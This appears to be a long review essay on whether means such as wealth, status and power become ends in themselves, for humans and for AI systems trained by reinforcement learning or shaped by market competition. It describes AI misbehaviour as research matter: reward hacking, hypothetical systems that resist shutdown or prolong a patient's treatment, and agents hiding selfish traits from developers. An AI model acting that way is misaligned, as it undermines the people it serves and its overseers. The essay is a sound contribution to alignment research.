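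The most informative experiment limited how much some participants could earn. Participants earned a chocolate for every ten noises, and knew that at some point a message would tell them whether they could earn more. When they had earned 12, some learned that they had reached their limit and others that they could continue. Those with the limit could still listen to the noise, but they listened to less of it and more music than the others did. They also rated themselves as happier during the task.

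If people loved accumulating chocolates for its own sake, the limit should have made them less happy by taking away something they wanted. Instead, it seems to have given them a stopping point that they had failed to set for themselves. The participants without a limit could also have stopped at 12, and would probably have been happier if they had. The effect of the question in the joke experiment supports the same interpretation, since people who want to own as many jokes as possible should not be put off by thinking about how many they can enjoy.

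This is good but not conclusive evidence against a terminal goal. People sometimes want things that make them unhappy. A gambler, for example, may feel better on a day when the casino is closed. Some participants may also have taken the message that they could continue as a request to do so. More generally, people who are given a button in a laboratory may assume that they are supposed to press it.

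Andy Lattal, a behavior analyst at West Virginia University, harshly criticized the research in *Overearning?*, a post on the Aubrey Daniels website. He thought Hsee and his colleagues had found only that college students earned more chocolates than they ate. He argued that people do more of whatever reinforces them, so something in the task must have reinforced the extra work, and the researchers never analyzed what it was. He also objected to calling persistence mindless and to measuring happiness with a rating scale.

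Lattal is right that the experiments don't identify what kept people pressing. They presumably didn't enjoy the noise, because participants cut back on it when the limit kept them from earning more. But earning another chocolate may have been slightly rewarding, even for someone who would never eat it. That would be a small version of what Mill described, and the reward would have to be weak enough for one question to overcome.

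No one appears to have published a direct replication, so the size of these effects remains uncertain. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the result might apply to real life, but that his team was not claiming it applies directly. He hoped others would run field studies.

The experiments count against a simple version of the continuing-use reading, which predicts that people will stop when further earning gets them nothing. But the participants had little chance to learn from experience that they were earning too much, because the earning phase had ended by the time they saw how many chocolates they had left over. Repeating the task with the same people on several days would show whether they learn to stop earlier.

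According to the Association for Psychological Science, Hsee and his colleagues speculate that overearning is a relic of times when people gathered resources merely to survive and could hardly have imagined having too much. The experiments don't test this. The participants may instead have learned during their own lives to work until they were tired, a rule that serves most people well in modern jobs, where more work usually means more pay. If so, they carried a useful routine into a setting where it had no use, somewhat like the game-playing agents that kept collecting keys they didn't need. This would support the training reading's claim that learning can have such effects, but the participants responded quickly to a question or a limit, which suggests that they had not acquired a new terminal goal.

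Points are more like money than chocolates are, because they are worth only what people can exchange them for. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee and colleagues, 2003) reported that points can change what people choose. In an experiment described on AcaWiki's page for the paper, students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream or work somewhat longer for a different reward. Adding points to such a choice can make the longer task look better simply because it earns more of them, even to people who would rather have the vanilla.

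Hsee attributes such effects to illusions. One is that points make returns look steady when they are diminishing. Twice the work earns twice the points, but a second gallon of ice cream gives less pleasure than the first. If Hsee is right, people are pursuing the right goal but misjudging how to reach it, and they should lose interest in points once they see the mistake. Mill's miser, by contrast, wants money even though he knows he will never spend it.

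### Telling a habit from a goal

Psychologists can test whether an action is a habit by making its outcome worthless and seeing whether the action continues. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed this outcome-devaluation test with rats at Cambridge around 1980. They trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, until those rats refused them. When they gave the rats the lever again, they delivered no pellets, so that the rats could not learn anything new about the results of pressing.

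When a rat no longer wants the pellets it gets by pressing a lever, it should press less if it was pressing to get them, but continue as before if it was pressing out of habit. In experiments that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, the rats pressed less, so they had been working for the pellets. Adams reported the following year that rats with much more training kept pressing after they stopped wanting the pellets.

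Allport's well-fed rats came close to meeting this test, since a full stomach also makes food less valuable. But he doesn't mention whether they still found food when they performed the task. If they did, the food may have kept the behavior going, so it need not have been a habit.

The effect of long training has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that people who had practiced for three days kept pressing a button for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it, while people who had practiced for one day pressed less. In 2018, in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that tried to create habits through extended practice, all of which failed. People do have habits, but these results make it risky to call a banker's work a habit just because he has done it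 for 40 years.

The people who earned chocolate cannot have had a habit of pressing that particular button, because it was new to them. They may have had a much older, more general habit of working for as long as work was available. An ordinary devaluation test could not show whether they did, because it examines a single familiar action.

The test also doesn't separate a habit from a terminal goal. Suppose an accountant inherits more than she can ever spend but keeps seeing clients. If she does this from habit, her office and calendar trigger the behavior, and closing the office should end it. If she wants money for its own sake, she will look for another way to earn it, perhaps by learning a new trade. A better test is therefore whether people find new ways to gain wealth they cannot use. Allport's businessman, who keeps making plans, looks more like someone with a goal than a habit, though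 a story about a type of person is weak evidence.

### Lottery winners

Lottery winners need their wages less, though they can still use the money. Because chance decides who wins, economists can compare winners with similar players who won little or nothing. If people work only for what their pay will buy, winners should work less, at least after a large prize.

Lottery winners do cut back on work, but usually not by much. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote studied Massachusetts lottery players who received their prizes in yearly installments, and estimated in 2001 that winners' earnings fell by about 11 cents for each dollar of the installment. In 2017, David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues published a larger study of Swedish players, which found that winners earned roughly 11,000 kronor less per year before tax for each million kronor they won. The drop came soon after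 the win and lasted.

These figures only mildly favor the continuing-use reading. Lottery winners work a little less and keep to the reduced level, as we would expect if they planned to spread the prize over the rest of their lives and still needed most of their salary. A love of money for itself doesn't explain why they cut back at all. But winners who keep working may do so for company, interest or the respect that a job brings. Most prizes are also far too small to make a salary useless, so lottery studies provide little evidence about people who already have more than they can spend.

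Longer historical comparisons have a similar weakness. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would need to work only 15 hours a week a century later. According to Chicago Booth Review, output per hour in the United States rose more than fourfold between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. But people also came to want more, so these figures are not clear evidence of overearning on a national scale. *The pursuit of happiness*, a reinforcement learning study, argues that getting used to what one has and comparing it with what others have both help to produce adaptive behavior, and may therefore be deeply entrenched. The same tendencies can trap people in a cycle of endless wants. If so, the extra money serves what people want at the time, even though it leaves them hardly more satisfied than their parents were.

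### Whether people want status for itself

Research on status also centers on comparison with others. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone because he seems able to help them reach their goals. They distinguish it from power, the ability to influence people by controlling resources or punishing them. People defer to the powerful because they have to. For example, a supervisor who got his job through his family may have power but no status.

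Anderson and colleagues set four conditions for calling a motive fundamental. Satisfying it must affect people's long-term well-being and health. It must lead to many kinds of behavior in many settings. It must not derive from another motive, as a wish for ice cream derives from hunger. It must also occur in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They turned these conditions into nine predictions, compared them with earlier research, and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental.

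Substantial evidence links status to well-being. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighborhoods, people who were one standard deviation higher in status were on average about 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. When business students left school for a job, their happiness rose or fell with their status. In a study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted positive and negative feelings better than any other need measured.

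People will also give up other things for status. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven out of ten said they would forgo a raise for a more impressive job title. File clerks, for example, liked the title "data storage specialist." Other research found that people often preferred to earn more than others even if everyone, including them, would earn less. They cared least about relative position for vacation time, which other people rarely see. These were mostly answers to hypothetical questions, so respondents didn't have to give anything up. But people's actual behavior suggests the same. In laboratory games, people give more to a group when others can see their contributions, and among some peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, chiefs competed for prestige by giving away their possessions.

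These chiefs treated wealth as a means to respect. Modern fortunes may sometimes serve the same purpose, which would let the continuing-use reading explain its hardest case. Anderson and colleagues point out that money raises someone's status only if he has more of it than the people around him. Consistent with this, studies in England, Denmark and the United States found that people were more satisfied when they earned more than others in their area. A billionaire whose friends are billionaires could therefore still gain rank from another billion that he will never spend. This remains a guess, since the studies covered ordinary residents. It could be tested, because if the very rich want rank, they should care much less about wealth that nobody else can know about.

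It would still leave open why people want the rank. Anderson and colleagues looked mainly at whether people seek status in order to belong, because other psychologists had proposed this. Status still predicted well-being when researchers controlled for how accepted and liked people felt, so it is probably not just a route to acceptance. But Anderson and colleagues also note that status brings influence over decisions and better access to scarce resources. Even if people don't seek status in order to be liked, they may want it only for these advantages. A motive can therefore pass the review's test and still be instrumental in the sense that matters here.

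The review also gives two reasons to expect the motive. Higher status helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which is the relic reading's account of humans. It also brings rewards in every social setting today, and Anderson and colleagues write that this alone could produce a strong and widespread desire for it. We can't decide between these explanations by finding the motive in every culture, because status brings rewards in every culture too.

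The evidence on differences between people is similarly hard to interpret. In one laboratory study, 88 percent of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank in their group, but when people thought about groups they belonged to, only 55 percent wanted to be at or near the top. In other studies, some participants preferred being an assistant in an art gallery to owning it. Yann LeCun had used such differences to argue that capable agents need not want to dominate. Anderson and colleagues attribute many of these differences to circumstances, because people chose a lower rank when they believed that their group expected it of them. They also allow that a fundamental motive can be much weaker in some people than in others because of genes or early experience. Allowing for this variation is reasonable, but it means that individual exceptions can't easily refute the claim that the motive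 is universal.

Anderson and colleagues argue that people want respect that others give freely, which people commonly earn by working hard and being generous. The review's conclusion does not extend to a wish for power. It left out research on dominance, in which people gain influence through fear and intimidation, and Anderson and colleagues remark that few if any scholars have proposed a fundamental need for dominance.

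## Models of when a means becomes an end

People want food, sex, comfort and respect, often without wanting children. It would seem more direct for natural selection to produce people who want descendants, work out for themselves how to get them, and value wealth only while it leads to children. Computer scientists and economists have modeled why selection might favor a desire for the means over a desire for the outcome. In both fields, the answer depends on the limits of what an individual can know or learn.

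### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the question of what an agent should want as a search problem. Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually learns to choose those that bring the most of a numerical reward. Normally an engineer sets the reward to match the task. Singh's team set only a measure of fitness, gave simulated agents many different rewards, and looked for the reward whose agents achieved the highest fitness over their lives. They define the best reward as

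r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where h is the history of an agent's life with a given reward, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, and E averages over chance and over the environments the agent might face. "Arg max" means the reward for which this average is highest.

The search runs across many lives and determines what agents find rewarding, much as natural selection does for animals. Within a single life, the reward stays fixed and the agent learns how to get it. One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives exactly when its fitness goes up. Because the search includes this candidate, the best reward can't do worse than it, but might do better.

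In the first experiment, the agent lived in a small grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always held food, but once the agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the next step. An open box closed again after about ten steps on average. Each meal added one to fitness. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

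The best reward function gave the most reward for eating, but it also gave more for opening a box than for leaving it shut, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. Agents with this reward function ate more over their lives than agents with the best fitness-based one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The agents opened them anyway, and so learned where the boxes were and how to reach them. When food appeared, they could eat it immediately.

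An observer who saw only the first half of such a life would see the agent working hard to open boxes with no benefit to its fitness. The agent would presumably have kept opening them even if food had never appeared, because its reward for doing so did not depend on finding any. Some other rewards made agents keep both boxes open more of the time, but those agents ate less because they did not stop to eat. The best reward balanced the drive for the means (opening boxes) against the drive for the outcome (eating), but the search had tested that balance only in environments of this kind.

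In the second experiment, which was harder, a simulated bird lived among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird couldn't see a worm until it reached it, and it planned its movements with a model of the world that ignored where it had already looked. It was rewarded both for eating and for novelty, meaning an action it had not recently taken in the same situation. The table gives the average number of worms that birds ate in 10,000 steps.

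| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Birds with the fitness-based reward ate about one worm each. They kept expecting food where they had eaten before and got stuck, so they did much worse than birds that moved at random. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, and birds with that reward searched the corridors systematically.

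Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. An agent with a long enough life, an unchanging world and a learning method certain to find the best behavior would do well with a simple fitness-based reward. The experiments are small, and the researchers decided in advance which features a reward could depend on, so the search could find only means they had thought to include. Neither world contains a second agent, so the experiments do not address rank.

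### Built-in and learned rewards

An agent can also come to like something during its life because that thing predicts reward. Reinforcement learning programs often keep a running estimate, called a value function, of how much reward will follow from each state, and they choose actions that lead to states with high estimates. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull similarly held that animals are born with a few drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that anything else becomes rewarding only by being paired with satisfying those drives.

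Hull's theory had trouble explaining curiosity. Rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any reward, and hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Singh and colleagues review the evidence that such behavior is inborn. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. Also, a learned reward loses its effect unless it is regularly paired with what it predicts, but the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without such pairing.

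Mill's theory is that the miser loves money because he has learned to connect it with satisfaction. If learned rewards fade in this way, his love of money should fade once he stops spending. But most people never stop spending, so their money stays connected with what it buys, and we can rarely tell from ordinary life whether their desire for it is inborn or learned. An inborn desire would more easily explain why someone still wants money long after he has stopped using it.

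### What the organism does not know

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) reach a similar conclusion from economic theory. They show that an individual who fully understood cause and effect in the world would do strictly better wanting only to maximize the expected number of descendants than also wanting food and sex for their own sake. But no animal has that understanding. Mutation and selection can fairly easily make people like carrots a little more, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be vastly harder.

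In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food that is at hand. Accepting leads to success (surviving long enough to reproduce) with probability p, and rejecting leads to success with probability q. The individual receives a rough signal of each probability and has to turn both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one is much more reliable than the other. Success is worth 1 to the individual, and accepting is worth an extra amount y whatever happens afterward. The individual therefore accepts whenever

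y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0.

The individual treats the option purely as a means if y is zero, and has a taste for it if y is positive. The best y is zero only if, in the cases where accepting and rejecting look equally good, they are equally good on average.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual observes it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the signal of q is a random number from 0 to 1 and carries no information. When the two options look equal, p averages 1/2, so accepting is really better by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The best taste is y = 1/3. By our calculation, someone without the taste succeeds 50 percent of the time, someone with it 52.5 percent, and someone who knew both probabilities 55.6 percent. The taste therefore closes a little under half of the gap between not knowing q and knowing it.

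A taste of this kind corrects a mistake, so its strength need not match the importance of the means. Samuelson and Swinkels point out, for example, that people do not need a taste for courtship if they like sex and know what leads to it.

Applying the same reasoning to status raises a problem for the relic reading. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people may understand social structure better than they understand the risks of hunting, and that they may invest in status for the sexual opportunities it indirectly brings. If our ancestors already liked food and sex, and could see that respected people got more of both, they had good reason to seek respect without any special taste for it. Selection would have favored a separate taste only if they still tended to underestimate how much status improved their fitness.

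Evolution may well have turned some means into ends for humans, because people have too few children to learn from experience which choices help them reproduce. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) develops this point, which is related to an earlier model in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001). Robson and Robalino compare natural selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The individual knows the local conditions, such as where food is plentiful this season. But some facts, such as the benefits of a balanced diet, become clear only over many generations, and an inherited taste can lead people to act on facts they could never learn alone.

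Their example has two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. An individual who tries each option once and then commits to the one that did better, choosing at random after a tie, will commit to B, the worse option, a third of the time. Someone born with a taste for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average, compared with 14/9 for the experimenter. If children inherit their parents' way of choosing, this small difference will make the line with the taste for A about twice as large as the other after ten generations.

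These models show that natural selection can favor an inborn taste for a means, but not that any particular human taste arose this way, and the details of the evolutionary history may matter. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas and distinctions from other work on evolution, and that taking these seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behavior.

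### Status among our ancestors and resources in AI training

A built-in drive for a means is therefore most likely when the outcome comes too late or too rarely to learn from, the individual cannot work out what leads to it, and the means has reliably led to it across many environments. Status in ancestral groups easily meets the first condition, since children arrived long after the efforts to gain it. The population records suggest that status also led to children fairly reliably, at least for men. It is much less certain that people couldn't work out what status was good for, because many of its benefits, such as a larger share of the food, came quickly and were easy to see.

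Wealth is a weaker candidate than status for something people have an inborn desire for. Robson and Robalino note that hunter-gatherers had no opportunities to save or borrow, so for much of human history there can have been little selection for a taste for saving. People today may want money because it brings respect or because they have learned its uses, without any inborn desire for money itself.

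Whether AI training meets the conditions depends on the task. A chatbot that receives a score after every reply gets prompt and frequent feedback, so it has little need for a drive toward anything in between. An agent that manages a simulated company for a year and receives one score at the end is more like the bird. However, training can repeat the simulated year many thousands of times, while a person has far fewer children, so the agent has a far better chance of learning when money helps. Money is also a reliable means only if the training tasks make it one. If every task came with a fixed budget, the agent would never learn that it does better with more money.

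Ordinary AI training also has no outer search over rewards. Engineers usually choose a reward, or a method for learning one, and the system trains on it. (Whether training still resembles natural selection closely enough to support the comparison is disputed separately.) But engineers have their own reason to reward a means, because when success is rare, a system learns faster if it is also rewarded for progress. People who judge a system's behavior may also reward progress unintentionally.

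### Mistaking value for reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a means gets into a system's reward in this way. In their first example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, if she likes ice cream, the assistant would help her more by finding a healthier ice cream than by cooking more vegetables.

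The paper distinguishes the reward of a state from its value. Reward is how good it is to be in that state now, and so represents the person's terminal goals. Value also includes the reward the state can lead to later if the agent acts as well as possible. Having a train ticket, for example, has no reward but considerable value. Marklund's team measure value by adding up how far future rewards exceed or fall short of their long-run average.

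An AI system often trains on a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the person really wants. Write r for the true reward, V* for value and r̂ for the proxy reward. The proxy reward conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β such that

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*,

with β greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only rescale the proxy reward, which makes no difference to the behavior it favors. The degree of conflation is β. When β is 1, the system treats value as if it were reward.

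Their main example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or try to move on. From the common state, an attempt to move reaches the instrumental goal with only a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, a move always reaches the terminal goal, after which the agent always returns to the common state. The agent can therefore stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but not at the terminal goal.

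With M = 100 and ε = 1/50, an agent that always moves on spends 50 steps in the common state on average, then one step at each goal. It earns 0 − 1 + 100 = 99 in 52 steps, or about 1.9 per step, and no other behavior earns more.

Now suppose that the proxy reward is correct except that it gives 5 for the instrumental goal. Moving on earns a proxy reward of (5 + 100)/52, or about 2.0 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy reward will stay there forever and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. The terminal goal is still worth 20 times as much as the instrumental one in proxy reward, but the agent can collect the 100 only once in 52 steps and the 5 at every step. Any proxy reward above about 2 for the instrumental goal would have the same effect.

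Even slight conflation can produce such an error. In this example, the value of the instrumental goal is about 95 higher than that of the common state, because the 100 is just one step away. A mixture of reward and value with just over 3 percent value is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

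### How human choices teach the wrong reward

Developers commonly show people pairs of short clips of a system's behavior, ask which clip they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. This method assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to choose the higher total. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund's team therefore assumes that a person adds the value of the clip's final state to the reward earned along the way.

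Suppose two clips start at the instrumental goal, and one stays there while the other moves to the terminal goal. The terminal goal's reward is 101 higher, but its value is only about 2.9 higher, because an agent that stays can still move on at the next step. According to the paper's model of choice, a person will prefer the clip that moves on about 95 percent of the time. That rate corresponds to a difference of 2.9, so a program built on the assumption that people choose by reward alone will learn 2.9 instead of 101. If all the clips are single steps like these, and the developer has unlimited data that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

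An agent's reward could come to favor power in the same way. Suppose that people who judge an agent's work prefer clips in which it ends up with a larger budget, because they expect it to do more good with the money. A reward learned from their choices would then favor having money. People would have unintentionally turned their instrumental goal into the machine's terminal goal, even though natural selection played no part in the machine's history.

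There is some evidence that learned rewards go wrong in practice. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on human feedback played the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where it had to pass a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of going to the key. Hand-written rewards can fail similarly. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to ride in circles.

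Marklund and colleagues add hypothetical cases. An AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The therapist could then do best by repeating one-minute exercises forever, since a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. Another system might earn proxy reward for taking steps toward its own shutdown, and so have reason to stay on and keep taking them. The paper describes this system as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. But self-preservation is still a means here, because the system stays on only to keep collecting reward for those steps. Preparing for shutdown has become the end.

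The paper's proof that slight conflation is enough covers only the three-state example, and a more general theorem remains to be found. Marklund and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever a highly rewarding state is hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding one is easy to revisit. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Rewarding a means is not always harmful, since engineers know ways to add rewards for progress without changing which behavior is best.

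The result supports only part of the training reading. In the three-state example, an agent trained successfully on the true reward would move on from the instrumental goal, so the means becomes an end only because the reward already defines it as one. The paper doesn't show that training can turn a means into a terminal goal when the reward is correct.

Rewarding a means greatly increased fitness in the experiments on boxes and worms, but Singh and colleagues tested each reward against true fitness and kept only what worked. They agree that designers should be cautious when writing rewards for subgoals by hand. Even a reward that has passed such a test may fail when the environment changes, as an inborn drive for rank may have done once people had contraception.

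### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. He compares it to sorting genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and terminal ones, which the organism exists to pass on. The genes for chlorophyll evolved early, and so much else came to depend on them that replacing them is now very difficult. As a result, they might look terminal, because they hardly ever change and other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on.

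Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. Children start with a few early values and find strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. We can describe which of the resulting goals have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. On this view, people who spend their lives building a fortune are forming their values as they do so, and they need not have an original purpose for the money.

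Critics reply that beliefs still distinguish means from ends. Someone who eats spinach only because she thinks it is healthy will stop if she learns that it isn't, while someone who likes the taste has no such reason to stop. They add that many people work at a job for years without coming to love it, so a means doesn't always become an end. Both replies have merit, but neither rules out intermediate cases, such as a man who began saving for his old age and would now find it painful, though not impossible, to stop.

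Singh and colleagues also argue that doing something for its own sake differs only in degree from doing it for a reward. Even sex, they argue, is only a predictor of evolutionary success, though a more direct one than childhood play. Their models separate reward from value only because a programmer defined them separately, and we have no guarantee that a brain or a trained neural network keeps them apart.

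If Ngo is right, there may be no fact about whether a person or a machine wants power purely for its own sake. We can still ask how firmly the pursuit of power is entrenched: how long it continues after it stops being useful, what the person or system gives up for it, and whether they find another way to gain power when one is blocked. The relic reading then becomes the claim that selection entrenched the pursuit in people but nothing has to entrench it in machines. Its opponents can answer that training may entrench it in machines too, or that it is not deeply entrenched in anyone and would fade if power stopped being useful. These claims still contradict one another, so most of the dispute remains.

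## Arguments over whether AI training resembles natural selection

On both the relic and the training readings, natural selection gave people their wish for status. Whether training could give a machine a similar wish depends on how much training has in common with natural selection. Some researchers think that competition between companies already puts AI under natural selection, which would make an analogy unnecessary. Others accept the analogy but disagree about whether training is more like evolution or the learning a person does in one lifetime. Either comparison is relevant to power-seeking only if training rewards systems for gaining money, access or influence.

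### Competition between AI systems

LeCun and Zador's reassurance rested on the premise that AI did not evolve. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes that premise in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. Companies build different AI agents for different customers. Developers make new agents by modifying old ones, and even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse data and designs that worked before. Customers then adopt some agents more than others. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. People abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as the rival browser Chrome.

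Hendrycks expects this process to favor undesirable agents. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law," so it will tend to do better, and competitors will copy it. Companies will also gain an advantage by checking their agents less and giving them bank accounts or the power to hire and fire. He thinks selection could change AI systems very quickly, since many generations of AI could pass within one human generation.

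Hendrycks calls an AI system's behavior "selfish" when it helps the system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. A program that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense without any concept of a person. He also points out that selfishness need not involve seeking power. An agent that hoards everything may spread less than one that gives some resources to similar agents, and elephants evolved to be smaller and weaker in places without predators. So even if his argument is right, it predicts systems that are good at spreading, which may or may not seek power for its own sake.

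His argument also differs from the training reading. He criticizes earlier accounts of AI risk for relying on training flaws that make a system value a means as if it were the goal, which he considers fragile mechanisms. Like defenders of the relic reading, he thinks natural selection produces dangerous traits more reliably than an accident of training would, but unlike them, he thinks AI is subject to natural selection.

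### Breeding instead of natural selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it therefore favors selfishness, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have far more puppies than others. But breeders have made most dogs meek and obedient, largely by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. An animal is usually defined as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that definition AI is domesticated, since people decided to build GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild.

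Lewontin's three conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Suppose that half of all agents in use will break the law when they can get away with it. If companies make 1.2 copies of each of these for every copy of a law-abiding agent, lawbreakers will make up 86 percent of the total after ten rounds of copying. If wary customers and regulators lower that number to 0.8, lawbreakers will make up only 10 percent. Both cases meet all three conditions, but the outcome depends on what the people doing the copying want.

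Hendrycks had anticipated this reply. He argues that people who choose between AI systems are not free to choose the ones they would prefer, because they have to stay competitive. If competition determines what breeders select, he sees little point in distinguishing breeding from natural selection. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They make a similar case for nuclear power. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers don't understand its inner workings well. But they point out that people bred crops and animals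 for thousands of years without understanding genes. Breeders sometimes got bad results, such as poisonous potatoes, but this did not make their selection blind.

The airline comparison works best where the customer is the one who gets hurt. Passengers have good reason to avoid an unsafe airline, but a company whose agent quietly cheats other companies may be very satisfied with it. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore depends heavily on laws and liability, as they recognize. If those are in place, their reply is convincing against Hendrycks's general claim that competition by itself favors selfish AI. Otherwise, we would have to know what the buyers of AI agents reward to judge whether the reply holds.

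An intelligent agent might also notice what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would have to be selfish already to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers successfully selecting against it. This reply is sound for natural selection, but a system could also acquire a wish for power during a single training run, and their paper does not cover instrumental convergence or forms of deception that don't build up gradually.

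They also warn that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed systems to be as lethal as possible. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI "went feral" and began copying itself without human supervision, then after enough generations of competition for computing power and money, it could well seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry has since written in an essay for Human Progress that self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

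Breeding also has limits, as Boudry notes in his summary of *The Selfish Machine*. After thousands of years of domestication, dogs still bite and cattle still fight for their lives at slaughter. If these drives are relics of a wild past, this is encouraging for AI, which has no wild ancestors whose drives people would have to breed out. Language models are a partial exception because they learn from text written by people who have such drives.

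### Drexler on systems that do not want anything

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed recent case that AI need not share our drives. He first published it in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025). That title went further than his argument, which allowed that AI systems can behave as if they had goals. He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*.

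Drexler first argues that the two processes select different things. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so animals' abilities all evolved in the service of survival and reproduction. AI developers select parameters, designs, training methods and data, and they judge these by how well the resulting system performs its tasks, not by whether that system continues to exist. Training also adjusts the same network step by step, so a poor intermediate version still helps produce a better one, unlike an animal that dies before reproducing.

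Drexler concludes that much of what organisms must have is optional for AI. An organism has to reproduce, keep itself going and act on the world to survive. Engineers can copy an AI system, update it from outside and run it only when they need it. Many copies of a system can also share what they learn, which preserves knowledge without preserving any individual copy. He thinks this produces "responsive agency" by default, the ability to apply intelligence to a task when someone asks.

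*The Resource Frame* also limits instrumental convergence to systems that act on final goals, and so have reason to seek resources or survival as means to them. It excludes planning systems that merely reason about such goals. Drexler accepts the argument for systems that do act on final goals, and he lists several ways such systems could arise, including reinforcement learning, imitation of people in the training text, and companies using AI to maximize profit. But he calls such agency contingent, meaning that it depends on choices developers can change, while an animal's drive to survive underlies everything else about it.

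A system can acquire a goal that its training objective doesn't include, which weakens Drexler's argument that training doesn't measure survival. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, although the reward did not include reaching it. People likewise want wealth and respect, although natural selection measured only descendants. The question is therefore whether survival or resources went along with success during training. Drexler could reply that a goal acquired in this way would still be contingent and therefore possible to correct, which is reasonable provided that developers find out about it.

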